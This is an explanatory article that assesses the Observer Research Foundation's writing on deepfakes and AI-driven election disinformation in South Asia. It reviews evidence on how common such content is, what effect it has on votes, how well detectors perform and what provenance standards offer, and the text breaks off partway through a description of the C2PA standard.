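# The Observer Research Foundation on deepfakes, disinformation and AI in elections

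## ORF's writing on AI and elections, and the threat it describes

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi that publishes on foreign policy, security, economics and technology. Its authors have written since 2019 about how foreign states and domestic parties could use false content online to sway elections, and since 2020 about deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings in which a person seems to say or do something they did not. Most of the argument is in two texts. Jaibal Naduvath, a vice president at ORF, published a short article on foreign interference in March 2024, a month before India's general election began. Rahul Batra published a much longer paper that November, after India and the United States had both voted. ORF states with each piece that the views are the author's own, and Naduvath and Batra describe slightly different dangers.

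### The institution and its donors

ORF dates from 1990, and the MacArthur Foundation, one of its American donors, describes it as independent and nonpartisan. Its largest donor is Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate with businesses from oil refining to mobile telecoms. According to ORF's list of domestic contributions, Reliance gave 232.5 million rupees (about 2.8 million US dollars) in core funding in 2024, out of some 394 million from all domestic donors. Foreign donors gave about 180 million that year, and ORF's list of them includes the Gates Foundation, the US State Department and the British, Japanese and Australian governments. Those governments are mostly China's rivals, which is relevant where the evidence on China is thin.

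ORF also takes money from the Indian government and from technology companies, whose conduct its authors judge. India's Ministry of External Affairs gave 32.4 million rupees for projects in 2024, and ORF runs its annual conference, the Raisina Dialogue, with that ministry. *The Caravan*, an Indian magazine, called the conference India's premier geopolitical forum in a 2019 profile, *Readiness and Reliance*. Facebook, Microsoft and Google together gave about 21 million rupees, under 4% of the year's total. Singh (2020), in *ORF too got China fund*, reported that the Chinese consulate in Kolkata gave ORF grants of 17.6 million rupees in 2016 and 2017. This funding does not seem to have made ORF's authors lenient towards the donors. They have since described China as a leading culprit, and Batra (2024), in *Elections, Accountability, and Democracy in the Time of A.I.*, calls demands that the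 Indian government made of AI companies before the election "ill-conceived". Funding could still affect which questions ORF's authors avoid, but we can't tell from a list of donors whether it does.

### Terms

A deepfake is audio, an image or video generated or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Some writers mainly mean video. Patil and Gori (2023), in the ORF article *Deep fake, disinformation, and deception*, describe realistic footage that replicates a person's face and expressions. Pawelec (2022), in a paper on deepfakes and democracy theory, refers to synthetic audio-visual media, which also includes sound. The wider sense is more useful for elections because the case Naduvath opens with was a phone call.

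A shallowfake, or cheapfake, is a misleading clip made with ordinary editing tools and no AI. Batra distinguishes shallowfakes from deepfakes in a note, adding that shallowfakes need a simpler setup but do the same kind of damage to public trust.

Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. The same file can be both, depending on who shares it and why. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and several Indian television channels broadcast it. Patil and Gori report that generative AI had probably produced it. Anyone who posted the picture to deceive was spreading disinformation, while the channels were spreading misinformation if they believed it was real. The picture was not a deepfake in the strict sense, because it didn't impersonate anyone.

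### The texts from 2019 to 2024

Samir Saran and Cledwyn Fernandez published *Subverting election 2019*, subtitled "International actors and the inside job", on 1 April 2019, ten days before India started voting that year. Ashish Jaiman's *Debating the ethics of deepfakes* followed on 27 August 2020. Lohani and Pandey (2021) wrote about campaigning in *Towards Informed Discourse and Voter Education*. They observed that online platforms had begun to overtake print as a source of election news and that these platforms let candidates address voters directly.

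ORF's writing on deepfakes turned to national security with Sameer Patil's article of 25 August 2023, which ORF lists once with Shourya Gori as co-author and once with Priya Shah. Patil and Gori treat deepfakes as a weapon for what they call cognitive warfare, or attempts to weaken an adversary by influencing how its population thinks. They cite a 2022 video of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his troops to surrender, which they concede was crude enough to spot. They also cite a 2019 video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, which they say helped to convince soldiers to attempt a coup. Forensic analysts never found signs of alteration in the Bongo video, so people may have mistaken genuine footage for a fake. Patil and Gori write that India had not yet seen a deepfake video from China or from people linked to its Communist Party, but that this "may be just a matter of time".

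Three more texts followed in 2024, the election year. Naduvath's *Flex, flux and the foreigner* came out on 19 March, Abhishek Sharma's *Election security, influence operations and Indo-Pacific* on 30 April, between the second and third of the seven rounds of voting, and Batra's paper on 20 November. Two weeks later, ORF held a talk on China's use of influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to shift opinion in another country. The announcement listed South Korea, Taiwan, India, Japan and the United States as targets.

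### Naduvath's account of foreign interference

Naduvath starts with Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. He regards it as the product of simpler times, when hacking e-mail and manipulating social media were enough, and claims that AI has since increased the scale of such interference and made those responsible very hard to trace. In his account, a foreign state first gathers personal data on another country's citizens in bulk, then uses AI to sort the data into profiles that expose voters' biases. It produces content to fit the biases of each group and pushes it through social media feeds, mass e-mail, robocalls (automated phone calls) and groups on WhatsApp and Telegram. Eventually the volume of content draws attention away from the issues that matter to voters and towards those that suit the foreign state.

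Naduvath bases his argument about data gathering and profiling on what China does at home. He writes that the Chinese state watches almost 1.4 billion citizens through many channels, and that party and security bodies use sorting software known locally as "one person, one file" to combine the results for each individual. He also cites the National Cyber Power Index 2022 from Harvard's Belfer Center, which ranked China second and Russia third overall, and China first for surveillance. He says China also "arguably possesses" the capability to collect and analyse detailed data on foreigners, which might come from large thefts, commercial data brokers, the dark web, industrial espionage, backdoors in exported telecoms equipment and sympathetic insiders.

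That is a fairly long inference from capability. A ranking of cyber power measures how strong a state is across many tasks. It doesn't show whether anyone in Beijing has built files on Indian or American voters, and Naduvath names no case in which a state did this to an electorate. Skill at profiling a state's own citizens may not carry over to foreigners either. A government can order its own ministries and companies to hand over records under a common identity number, but abroad it has to steal or buy them piecemeal, so the profiles will be patchier.

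Patil and Gori come closest to giving an Indian example. They relay a claim by New Kite Data Labs, an American data analytics firm, that a Beijing company called Speech Ocean hired people in Punjab and in Jammu and Kashmir, both sensitive border regions, to record scripted words and conversations, and sent the recordings to servers in China. According to New Kite, Speech Ocean has clients with ties to the Chinese military. Patil and Gori suggest that the recordings could help to train deepfake voices, but say that their purpose remains unknown. Developers of ordinary speech recognition software need the same kind of recordings. Even if these were meant for deepfakes, they would help someone to imitate a Punjabi speaker but would not show how that speaker votes.

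Naduvath writes about tailored content almost entirely in the conditional. He says it "could be used" to target specific groups, and that the algorithms that choose what users see would help it reach them. The best-documented case in these texts of a Chinese campaign using AI video involved generic clips that few people watched. Patil and Gori describe two such clips from 2022, in which AI-generated newsreaders for an outlet called "Wolf News" criticised the United States on gun violence and promoted a US–China summit. The clips were made with a commercial product from Synthesia, a British firm.

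For distribution, Naduvath cites an actual event. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone message in an imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. The call shows that a cloned voice can reach voters cheaply through a channel no platform moderates, but it is weak support for a theory of foreign interference. No foreign state was behind it, and it involved little or no profiling. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, had admitted to commissioning it by the time the article appeared. Naduvath also places the call in the Republican primary, although it targeted Democratic voters.

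Naduvath's account needs a separate explanation of how a foreign operator could swamp WhatsApp and Telegram groups. A social media algorithm can show a post to strangers, but no algorithm ranks the messages in a WhatsApp group, so content spreads only if members forward it. The operator must therefore either get accounts into a great many groups or make something that Indians choose to pass on. Naduvath does not say which he means, and he offers no evidence that swamping displaces other subjects. To show that, a researcher would have to sample groups over a campaign, trace messages to a foreign source, and find that talk of prices or jobs fell as those messages rose. The claim is about attention, so it could be true even if no voter changed their mind about a candidate. That makes it more plausible than a claim of mass persuasion, but harder to connect to an election result.

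The article also cites two opinion surveys. In one, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a large majority of American voters thought unregulated AI would probably cause an accidental catastrophe. In the other, from the World Economic Forum, over half of respondents picked AI-generated disinformation as likely to cause a material crisis in 2024. Both surveys measure how worried respondents were, and the American question was not about elections.

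The claim that AI leaves "little possibility of traceback" looks too strong. While India was still voting in 2024, OpenAI attributed one operation aimed at the election to a named Israeli firm, as Batra reports. AI firms keep records of how customers use their models, so an operator who relies on a commercial model leaves evidence with the firm that made it. This matters for testing the other claims, because if foreign operators were untraceable, we would expect to find none whether they were absent or very skilled.

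### Batra's marginal voters

Batra allows for domestic culprits as well as foreign ones, particularly political adversaries, and he makes a more modest claim about votes. He writes that most people's choice is "largely premeditated" and that the effects of AI-written propaganda are not yet evident, but he sees a danger that "marginal groups" exposed to manipulation could tilt an election. In context, "marginal groups" seems to mean the minority of voters still open to persuasion, rather than people on the margins of society. He cites what he calls a study for all of this, which his endnote identifies as a May 2024 article by Dylan Walsh for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

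Batra's argument begins with a reason to worry less, since propaganda can sway few people if most voters have already decided. The threat then depends on contests being close, but Batra does not calculate how close they would have to be. Suppose a share *u* of those voting are undecided, a share *e* of the undecided see a fake, and a net share *s* of those who see it switch from candidate A to candidate B. Each switch takes a vote from A and adds one to B, so the gap between them moves by 2 × *u* × *e* × *s*. With invented figures of 10%, 20% and 5%, the gap moves by 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 votes in a constituency where a million people vote. A fake that only keeps one side's supporters at home, as the New Hampshire caller intended, moves the gap half as far per person affected.

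So the argument can work, but it needs all of the following.

- Most voters have settled on a choice before the fakes reach them. Repeated interviews with the same voters through a campaign would show how many had, and a claim about India would need Indian interviews. Batra supplies none.
- Undecided voters see the fakes. View counts cannot show this. Batra notes that a parody of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice drew over 120 million views after Elon Musk shared it, and asks how many viewers knew it was fake and whether it changed their opinion of Harris, but he leaves both questions open. People who follow political clips may well be those who decided long ago. For Russia's 2016 campaign Batra cites a study of Twitter users by Gregory Eady and colleagues, who found that exposure fell mainly on strong Republicans.
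- The fakes change what undecided voters do, and mostly in one direction. This takes an experiment with a control group, or a comparison of similar voters who did and did not see the material. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Rival fakes could also cancel out.
- The contest is close enough, and the voters who move live in the right place. India elects its lower house by constituency, so 2,000 switched votes can decide a seat with a margin of 1,500 and do nothing in one with a margin of 100,000. Published results would show how many seats were within reach.
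- AI adds something that older methods could not. Batra reports a concern that AI audio and video are more persuasive than text and likelier to go viral. That compares one kind of AI output with another. The comparison he needs is between a deepfake and a clip that somebody cut misleadingly on a laptop.

Neither Naduvath nor Batra fully explains how a modest operation could change an election result, but their arguments can be combined. Batra describes contests close enough for a few thousand people to decide, and the profiling Naduvath describes could find those people. A foreign state that could identify undecided voters in marginal seats would need to reach far fewer people than one that floods a whole country. However, Naduvath gives no example of a state profiling foreign voters in this way, and relies on capability and conjecture for that step.

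## What Batra reported from the 2024 elections, and what later studies measured

Batra drew on about a hundred press reports, expert comments and policy papers and collected no data of his own. Only a handful of the sources concern Bangladesh, Pakistan or Sri Lanka. This kind of review can show that a fake existed, but not how many people saw it or how typical it was, because reporters seldom write about the ordinary messages surrounding a striking one.

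### Cases from South Asia

In Bangladesh's January 2024 election, deepfakes showed two independent candidates announcing withdrawals that had not happened. These are probably the most serious fakes in Batra's paper, because a supporter who believed one had no reason to vote for the candidate, even if their opinion of the candidate hadn't changed. Batra gives no viewing figures and doesn't say how the two candidates did. He also writes that pro-government networks circulated fake videos targeting the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, the main opposition, and that the party "consequently" boycotted the election. But the party boycotted because the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, refused its demand for a neutral caretaker government to run the election, a demand over which it had also boycotted the 2014 vote.

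In Pakistan, the party of imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan used a clone of his voice, with his consent, six times between December 2023 and July 2024, including for a victory speech in February. Each message came with a statement that the voice was not really Khan's. Batra thinks voters trusted the messages because they saw that Khan was at a severe disadvantage, and that the government's counter-messaging had little effect. One of his sources is an interview with Jibran Ilyas, the campaign volunteer who used the technology and had an interest in calling it a success.

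In Sri Lanka, a shallowfake made without AI showed Donald Trump apparently endorsing Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who won the presidency that September. Dissanayake's opponents used the clip to accuse his alliance of spreading misinformation, so it may have done him some harm. Batra's source dates from May, four months before the vote.

His two main Indian examples were shallowfakes too. In one, Home Minister Amit Shah seemed to say that the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) would end certain social guarantees for minorities. In the other, Yogi Adityanath, chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, seemed to criticise Prime Minister Narendra Modi for neglecting the families of people killed in a 2019 terrorist attack. Batra says such claims could swing support in crucial constituencies, but he offers no evidence that they did.

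Batra adds that women candidates in Bangladesh and India were among the first targets, and that sexualised deepfakes can destroy a woman's credibility or keep her out of politics. He names no candidate. His sources are a blog post from May 2023, a year before India voted, and a newspaper column by the politician Shashi Tharoor. The harm is plausible, but it would be hard to measure by any of the methods described below, because a woman who decides not to stand doesn't show up in message data or election results.

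### STOIC and foreign interference

Batra writes that there was no evidence of "direct, identifiable AI-generated foreign interference" in the Indian election. He cites Naduvath's article, which came out a month before voting began and so can't support a finding about the election. His next sentence describes an apparent counterexample, in which STOIC, an Israeli firm that manages political campaigns, used OpenAI's models to produce content against the BJP and in favour of the opposition Congress party.

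STOIC was a foreign firm that used AI to write comments, and OpenAI identified its operation. Batra's word "direct" could exclude the operation only if it means interference by a foreign state. That reading is possible, because a firm for hire could have been working for anybody. BOOM's *Meta, OpenAI Combat Manipulated Content Targeting Indian Elections, Sikh Groups* reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the BJP was a target of interference "by and/or on behalf of some Indian political parties". If he was right about STOIC, the operation was domestic campaigning outsourced abroad. OpenAI named no client, so its account doesn't support his claim.

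India was a minor target for STOIC, which mostly wrote about the Gaza conflict for audiences in the United States, Canada and Israel, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024). The firm began posting English-language comments about India in early May, and OpenAI stopped this within 24 hours. The wider operation attracted little if any engagement except from its own fake accounts. OpenAI rated it 2 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond the people running it. A 2 means that the operators posted on several platforms but people outside the network did little to amplify them. OpenAI cautions that the engagement figures may be incomplete because Meta and X had already removed many of the accounts. Meta also banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China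 and Israel*.

Batra gets two details wrong. He places the disruption just before the last round of voting on 1 June, but that is when OpenAI announced it. He also says that OpenAI's "generative adversarial network models" produced the articles and comments, which were in fact written by OpenAI's text models. A generative adversarial network is an older kind of image generator, in which one neural network learns to make pictures that a second can't tell from real ones. OpenAI mentions such networks only as the probable source of the accounts' profile pictures, and it describes no deepfake of an Indian politician.

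It would be more accurate for Batra to say that AI-made foreign interference occurred, but nobody has shown it reached Indian voters in any number. OpenAI could only see its own customers, and an operator who runs a downloaded model privately leaves no records with an AI company, so there may have been more interference than the STOIC case. The other operations that OpenAI caught that spring give some reason to think that scale alone achieves little. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) covers five operations, including networks from Russia, China and Iran, and none scored above 2. AI helped them post more comments, but engagement from real users did not increase.

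### Counting incidents and measuring shares

Batra also reports that the Indian campaign "had few instances of deepfake content". Researchers have tested claims like this by counting the incidents that journalists or officials report, or by sampling what people received and measuring the share that was AI-generated.

Incident counts depend heavily on what they include. An analysis presented by DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, found 62 AI-related cases in India in 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024, but these include translation and personalised campaign messages. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of 215 instances of electoral deepfakes in 50 countries during 2024. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted 235 incidents in 46 countries going back to 2020, as reported by Gibson (2026) in *Surge in election-related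 deepfakes*. Surfshark's total is close to the one CIVICUS cites even though it covers more than six years rather than one, so the two counts almost certainly use different rules.

Most of the disagreement about India comes from how deepfakes are defined. Batra thought the campaign had few. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) describes the same campaign but includes uses that deceived nobody or had the subject's approval, such as an AI-made video of Modi dancing that Modi himself shared.

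Counts also miss fakes that nobody reports. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, writes that Taiwan has let candidates ask the police to examine suspected deepfakes of themselves since 2023, but that the official channel has not received one report about an election deepfake in three years. Lin argues that the law's safeguards make it ineffective and that the danger is growing. People also mistake genuine footage for deepfakes. In November 2023, Modi warned about deepfakes after seeing a video that appeared to show him performing a folk dance, but Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, notes that the footage was genuine and showed a lookalike.

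Shares are harder to obtain because WhatsApp messages are private. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020) used a 2019 dataset from more than 5,000 public groups that the researchers could find and join. About a quarter belonged to the BJP or to religious groups that loosely supported it, and 5% to Congress. The researchers could not estimate how far this sample differed from WhatsApp as a whole.

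Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, started from people instead. They recruited 3,547 participants across nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, who agreed to donate their WhatsApp data. Software on each phone stripped out identifying details and blurred faces. The donations covered about 6,500 groups and 2.1 million images from March to July 2024. The researchers then took a random tenth of the images and ran them through three stages:

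1. An AI model, Gemma 3, picked out images that might be AI-generated.
2. A second model, GPT-4o, checked the first one's choices.
3. Human experts reviewed the 3,158 images that the models had flagged.

This process identified 0.7% of the images as AI-generated. Chauchard and Garimella also tested the first stage, which caught 98% of images from the generator Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% from FLUX.1, whose output is more realistic. Correcting for the misses raised the estimate to about 1.1% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 1.8%). FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, after data collection ended, so its images can't be among those missed, but detection would be harder if the study were repeated today.

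Most of the AI images they found were harmless. Two thirds were greetings, devotional pictures and similar social pleasantries, and another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, and of the few that were partisan, 84% favoured the BJP. A tenth of 2.1 million is 210,000 images, so these percentages imply about 1,500 confirmed AI images, of which around 55 were political. Even with the correction, only roughly one in every 2,500 images in the sample was AI-made and political.

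The study is the best available evidence for Batra's "few", but it has gaps in the places where deepfakes are most likely to be.

- It covers images, while the fakes that Batra describes were videos and voice recordings. DiResta (2026), in *Democracy vs Deepfakes*, cites reports of more than 50 million AI-generated voice calls in two months of the campaign. None of these would appear in a collection of WhatsApp images.
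- Blurring protects people's privacy, but it removes the part of a picture that a face swap alters. A reviewer may therefore have missed some of the fakes that matter most.
- Participants chose to take part. Somebody who runs a covert propaganda network has little reason to hand over the group chats.
- Uttar Pradesh is one state, and a Hindi-speaking one that the BJP governs. The results may not carry over to Tamil Nadu or West Bengal.

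Two smaller measurements also found little AI content. Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections* reports that about 2% of the election stories checked by Google's Project Shakti concerned deepfakes or AI-generated content. It also cites a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in Uttar Pradesh, of which 1% contained AI content.

Even a small share of AI content could matter if the deceptive items were the ones that spread. Chauchard and Garimella found that AI images were less likely than other images to carry WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. However, an earlier draft by Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, examined only viral items from rural groups. AI content was rare there too, but it leaned towards deception, propaganda and political memes, along with erotic videos and inspirational messages. So the AI content that spreads most may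 be more deceptive than typical AI content. In the United States, *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) analysed 239,526 Instagram images and found that AI-made content did not attract more engagement by itself but did when combined with a meme.

### Why Indian campaigners made few deepfakes

Batra's explanation comes from Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur whose department built a deepfake detector. Vatsa says that training AI models in languages other than English takes massive investment and a large workforce, which limits the supply of "sophisticated deepfakes".

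This may explain why convincing videos with lip movements matched to Hindi or Tamil speech were scarce in 2024, but not why deceptive fakes in general were scarce. Indian parties were already cloning voices cheaply, as the title of the article Batra cites for Vatsa's view shows, and DiResta describes a politician who appeared in campaign material speaking four languages he doesn't know. A campaign that could clone its own candidate's voice could also have cloned an opponent's.

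For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including people who make such material. They interviewed 37 of them in India in June 2024, just after the voting. The Indian group included political consultants, influencers, founders of AI firms, journalists and fact-checkers. The researchers sort AI portrayals of politicians into four types, based on whether the maker hides the use of AI and whether the portrayal helps or hurts the politician. They use "deepfake" for only one of these types.

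| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | "Soft fake", such as Modi's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fake", such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's consent |
| **Attacking** | "Deep roast", such as opposition leaders pasted into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake", such as a speech altered to include something damaging |

Their interviewees preferred the other three. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team made an image deliberately cartoonish because viewers who liked the message didn't care whether the picture was real. Another reason was fear of the law. After a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna made national news and Modi spoke against the technology, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, stopped making such content for a while and later added visible watermarks. Influencers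 feared losing the trust their accounts had built over years.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Vatsa is right, deceptive fakes should become more common as models get better at Indian languages. If Daepp and colleagues are right, established firms and influencers will avoid such fakes for as long as they fear prosecution or disgrace, however good the models become. Anonymous troll accounts and operators abroad should produce more of them, because they have less to lose. The interviews are weaker evidence about these groups, since consultants who agree to speak to researchers have reasons to appear scrupulous, and the least scrupulous probably weren't interviewed.

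Daepp and colleagues also found uses of AI that a count of deepfakes would not include. One influencer said ChatGPT could write many different captions for the same paid campaign, so that fact-checkers wouldn't notice identical posts. Other creators adapted videos to the caste and occupation of their intended audience. This resembles the tailored propaganda that Naduvath expected from a foreign state, but Indians were making it for Indian politics.

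### Effects on votes

Incident counts and shares of content don't measure whether anyone voted differently. They also don't measure reach, since a thousand fakes can go unseen while a single one that makes up a negligible share of all content reaches millions of people.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated the effect of AI on the 2024 elections. They reason that an AI-made falsehood has to reach voters who are already overwhelmed with campaign messages, and then persuade them, which even well-funded campaigns struggle to do. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 40 American field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about two million persuadable Americans received political advertising on social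 media for eight months, with only small effects on turnout.

They also doubt that better fakes deceive more people. They argue that misinformation spreads when it suits what people already believe, and that an old photograph with a false caption is usually enough. India's 2024 campaign fits this argument, since the clips of Shah and Adityanath caused a national row without any AI.

The argument is strongest against the fear that AI propaganda will change many people's opinions of a party. But most of the evidence for it is American, and an average effect of zero is compatible with Batra's scenario, in which a few undecided voters settle a close seat. The argument is also weaker against fakes about the election itself. Simon and Altay accept that people update quickly on plain facts from sources they trust, and give the death of Queen Elizabeth II as an example. Candidates are such a source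 for their supporters, and the Bangladeshi withdrawal videos exploited that trust.

The same trick was used in Ireland's 2025 presidential election, when a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly pulling out and saying that the election was off. Vijay Rangarajan, who heads Britain's Electoral Commission, said that a similar video in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes", according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. Connolly won, so the video wasn't decisive, but she may still have lost votes because of it. To test Rangarajan's claim, a researcher would need to compare turnout among similar supporters who did and didn't see the fake before voting.

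### Elections since 2024

Several analysts think the calm of 2024 did not last. In *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Badgi describes deepfakes as increasingly common in elections worldwide and argues that governments struggle to tell deception from political expression and to enforce their rules before misleading content reaches voters. CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found that people used AI in the 2025 elections for financial scams, attempts to lower turnout and more sophisticated disinformation. Graphika examined three recent elections in *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) and concluded that AI makes it easier for state-linked actors to produce large amounts of bilingual content suited to local politics. Daepp and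 colleagues expected legal and reputational fears to restrain these actors least.

Badgi's claim doesn't contradict Chauchard and Garimella, who studied one Indian state two years earlier. Rising incident counts can't establish the claim either, because it is about prevalence. If journalists reported one fake in a hundred in 2024 and one in twenty in 2026, reported incidents would rise fivefold even if the number of fakes stayed the same. Growth in the total volume of AI content would also raise the count without making deception a larger share of what voters see. Prevalence may well have risen since 2024, now that realistic video is much easier to make. Uttar Pradesh is due to elect its state assembly in early 2027, and a second round of data donation there, with video and audio included, could show how much the 1.1% figure has changed.

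## Detection, labelling and media literacy

Batra divides the technical remedies into debunking (detecting a fake after it appears) and pre-emption (marking content at creation). Neither he nor Naduvath expects technology to be enough, and both want policy to build citizens' awareness as well.

### The cues and why they fade

Batra lists several flaws that can reveal a deepfake. The person may blink unnaturally, because early generators learned from photographs of people whose eyes were nearly always open. Parts of the body may look distorted. Light may fall on the face from a different direction than on the room behind it, or change from one frame to the next. The lips may not match the words, since a speaker has to close them to say "m", "b" or "p", but a poor fake leaves them open. Analysts can also compare a video of a world leader with that leader's habits, such as how they move their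 head when they stress a word.

Batra and Naduvath both expect forgers to get past these cues. If software can measure a flaw, the maker of a generator can train against it by running each fake through a detector and adjusting the generator until the detector's score falls. Batra points out that research on detection can therefore end up improving the fakes. For example, researchers published blinking as a cue in 2018, and fakes that blinked normally soon followed.

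Naduvath calls this a "perennial cat-and-mouse game" and mentions two detectors designed to avoid it. RADAR, which detects AI-written text, is trained against a program that rewrites text to evade it. Intel's FakeCatcher looks for the faint colour changes that blood flow causes in a real face. He thinks both are still unproven.

### How detectors perform now

Most current detectors are neural networks that learn their own cues from labelled examples, so they do best on fakes that resemble those examples. They do worse on files that people have circulated.

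Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a mostly American database of political deepfakes, which also includes genuine items. The best commercial image tool, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% of the images correctly. Three commercial video tools classified between 45% and 77% of the videos correctly. About four fifths of the videos were fake, so a program that labelled every video fake would have been more accurate than all three.

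Results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, are similar. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on it and open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine file, so a detector that starts near 100% and loses half does no better than chance. Poor tuning explains some of this. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the settings of one simple open-source detector and raised its result by 18 points to 81%, one point below the best commercial tool.

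Audio is probably the more important test for India, where campaigns were already cloning voices in 2024. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered 24,529 clips of 180 public figures from seven social platforms, in 14 languages including Hindi. They measured each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set to miss the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine clips. Random guessing would score 50%. Eleven research detectors scored between 40% and 50%, including one that had scored 0.15% on a standard laboratory test. Three of them scored 37%, 43% and 47% on Hindi. Li and colleagues blame the high error rates on the platforms' compression and re-encoding, and on voice generators that were absent from the detectors' training data.

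Detectors that work on English speech can also fail on Indian languages, but developers can fix much of this with better data. Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, found that a detector with 94% accuracy on English speech was only 48% accurate on Indian languages. The same design reached 91% after training on Indian speech, and their new model reached 98%. Such data is starting to appear. Kumar, Verma and More (2025), in *IndieFake Dataset*, released 27 hours of genuine and fake English speech from 50 Indian speakers because existing collections lacked such accents.

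Fakes from unfamiliar generators are harder to detect. Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, trained small classifiers on Indian-language fakes from one to four voice generators and tested them on two generators excluded from training. The classifiers caught as few as 7% of the new fakes after training on one generator, and 51% after training on four. A forger who switches to a new tool therefore has an advantage until developers add its output to their training data.

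The best recent figures come from a company testing its own product. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.96% accuracy on laboratory speech compressed with the kind of codec that WhatsApp uses, so compression alone need not defeat a detector. The product also missed only 17 of 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. Those fakes came from the collection that supplied Rai and colleagues' unfamiliar fakes. It contains no genuine speech, so this test couldn't measure false alarms. On Li and colleagues' Hindi clips from social media, the product caught 79.1% of fakes and correctly accepted 99.7% of genuine speech.

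The product did much worse on small edits. It caught only about a third of fakes that replaced a single word in a genuine English recording, and under 5% when the fake part made up less than a tenth of the clip. This is a serious weakness for elections, because changing one word of a politician's speech may be enough to do damage.

Fake video of events is a problem even when no politician appears in it. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used the opening frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies to generate 16,056 fake ones. Human reviewers recognised 52.9% of the fakes from closed-source generators. AI models trained specially for the task caught 46.0% of fakes, but only 1.4% after a simulation of the effects of sharing. Lin and colleagues found that further compression and blurring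 made little difference to most detectors, but their files came from social media, which had already degraded them. Cues about blinking and lips would be little help against a fake video of, for example, a riot outside a polling station.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

A platform that scans everything also risks wrongly flagging many genuine files, because they vastly outnumber AI-made ones. For example, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI-made and other images might scan 100,000 images. If 1.1% of them were AI-made, the share that Chauchard and Garimella estimated for WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh, the detector would correctly flag about 1,045 images and wrongly flag about 4,945.

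- Of the 1,100 AI-made images, it flags 1,045.
- Of the 98,900 other images, it wrongly flags 4,945.

Only 1,045 of the 5,990 alarms are correct, or about 17%. In general, if a share *p* of files are AI-made, and the detector flags a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Few of the AI images in Uttar Pradesh were political, so if the detector caught political and other AI images equally well, roughly one alarm in 150 would be for a political AI image.

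When fakes are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. If 1.1% of files were fake, as before, a detector with Selvarajan and colleagues' Hindi figures would miss one fake in five, but about 75% of its alarms would be correct. Checking only files that somebody already suspects also helps. If, hypothetically, 30% of those were fake, 89% of the 95% detector's alarms would be correct.

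Even when a detector is right, it shows only that someone used AI. The human rights organisation WITNESS told the Indian government in its *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025) that detectors are inconsistent and can't distinguish between different uses of AI. A detector could flag a speech that a candidate used AI to dub into Tamil in the same way as a forged confession.

### Provenance and the C2PA standard

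With pre-emption, the maker of a file attaches a record of its provenance (who made it, when and with what tools), and viewers check that record instead of searching the file for flaws. Batra's main example is the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. For example, a news photographer at a rally can use a camera that supports the standard to attach this record to a picture.

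1. **Creation.** The camera records the time, the device and the fact that it captured the image. An AI image generator that supports the standard would record that it generated the image.
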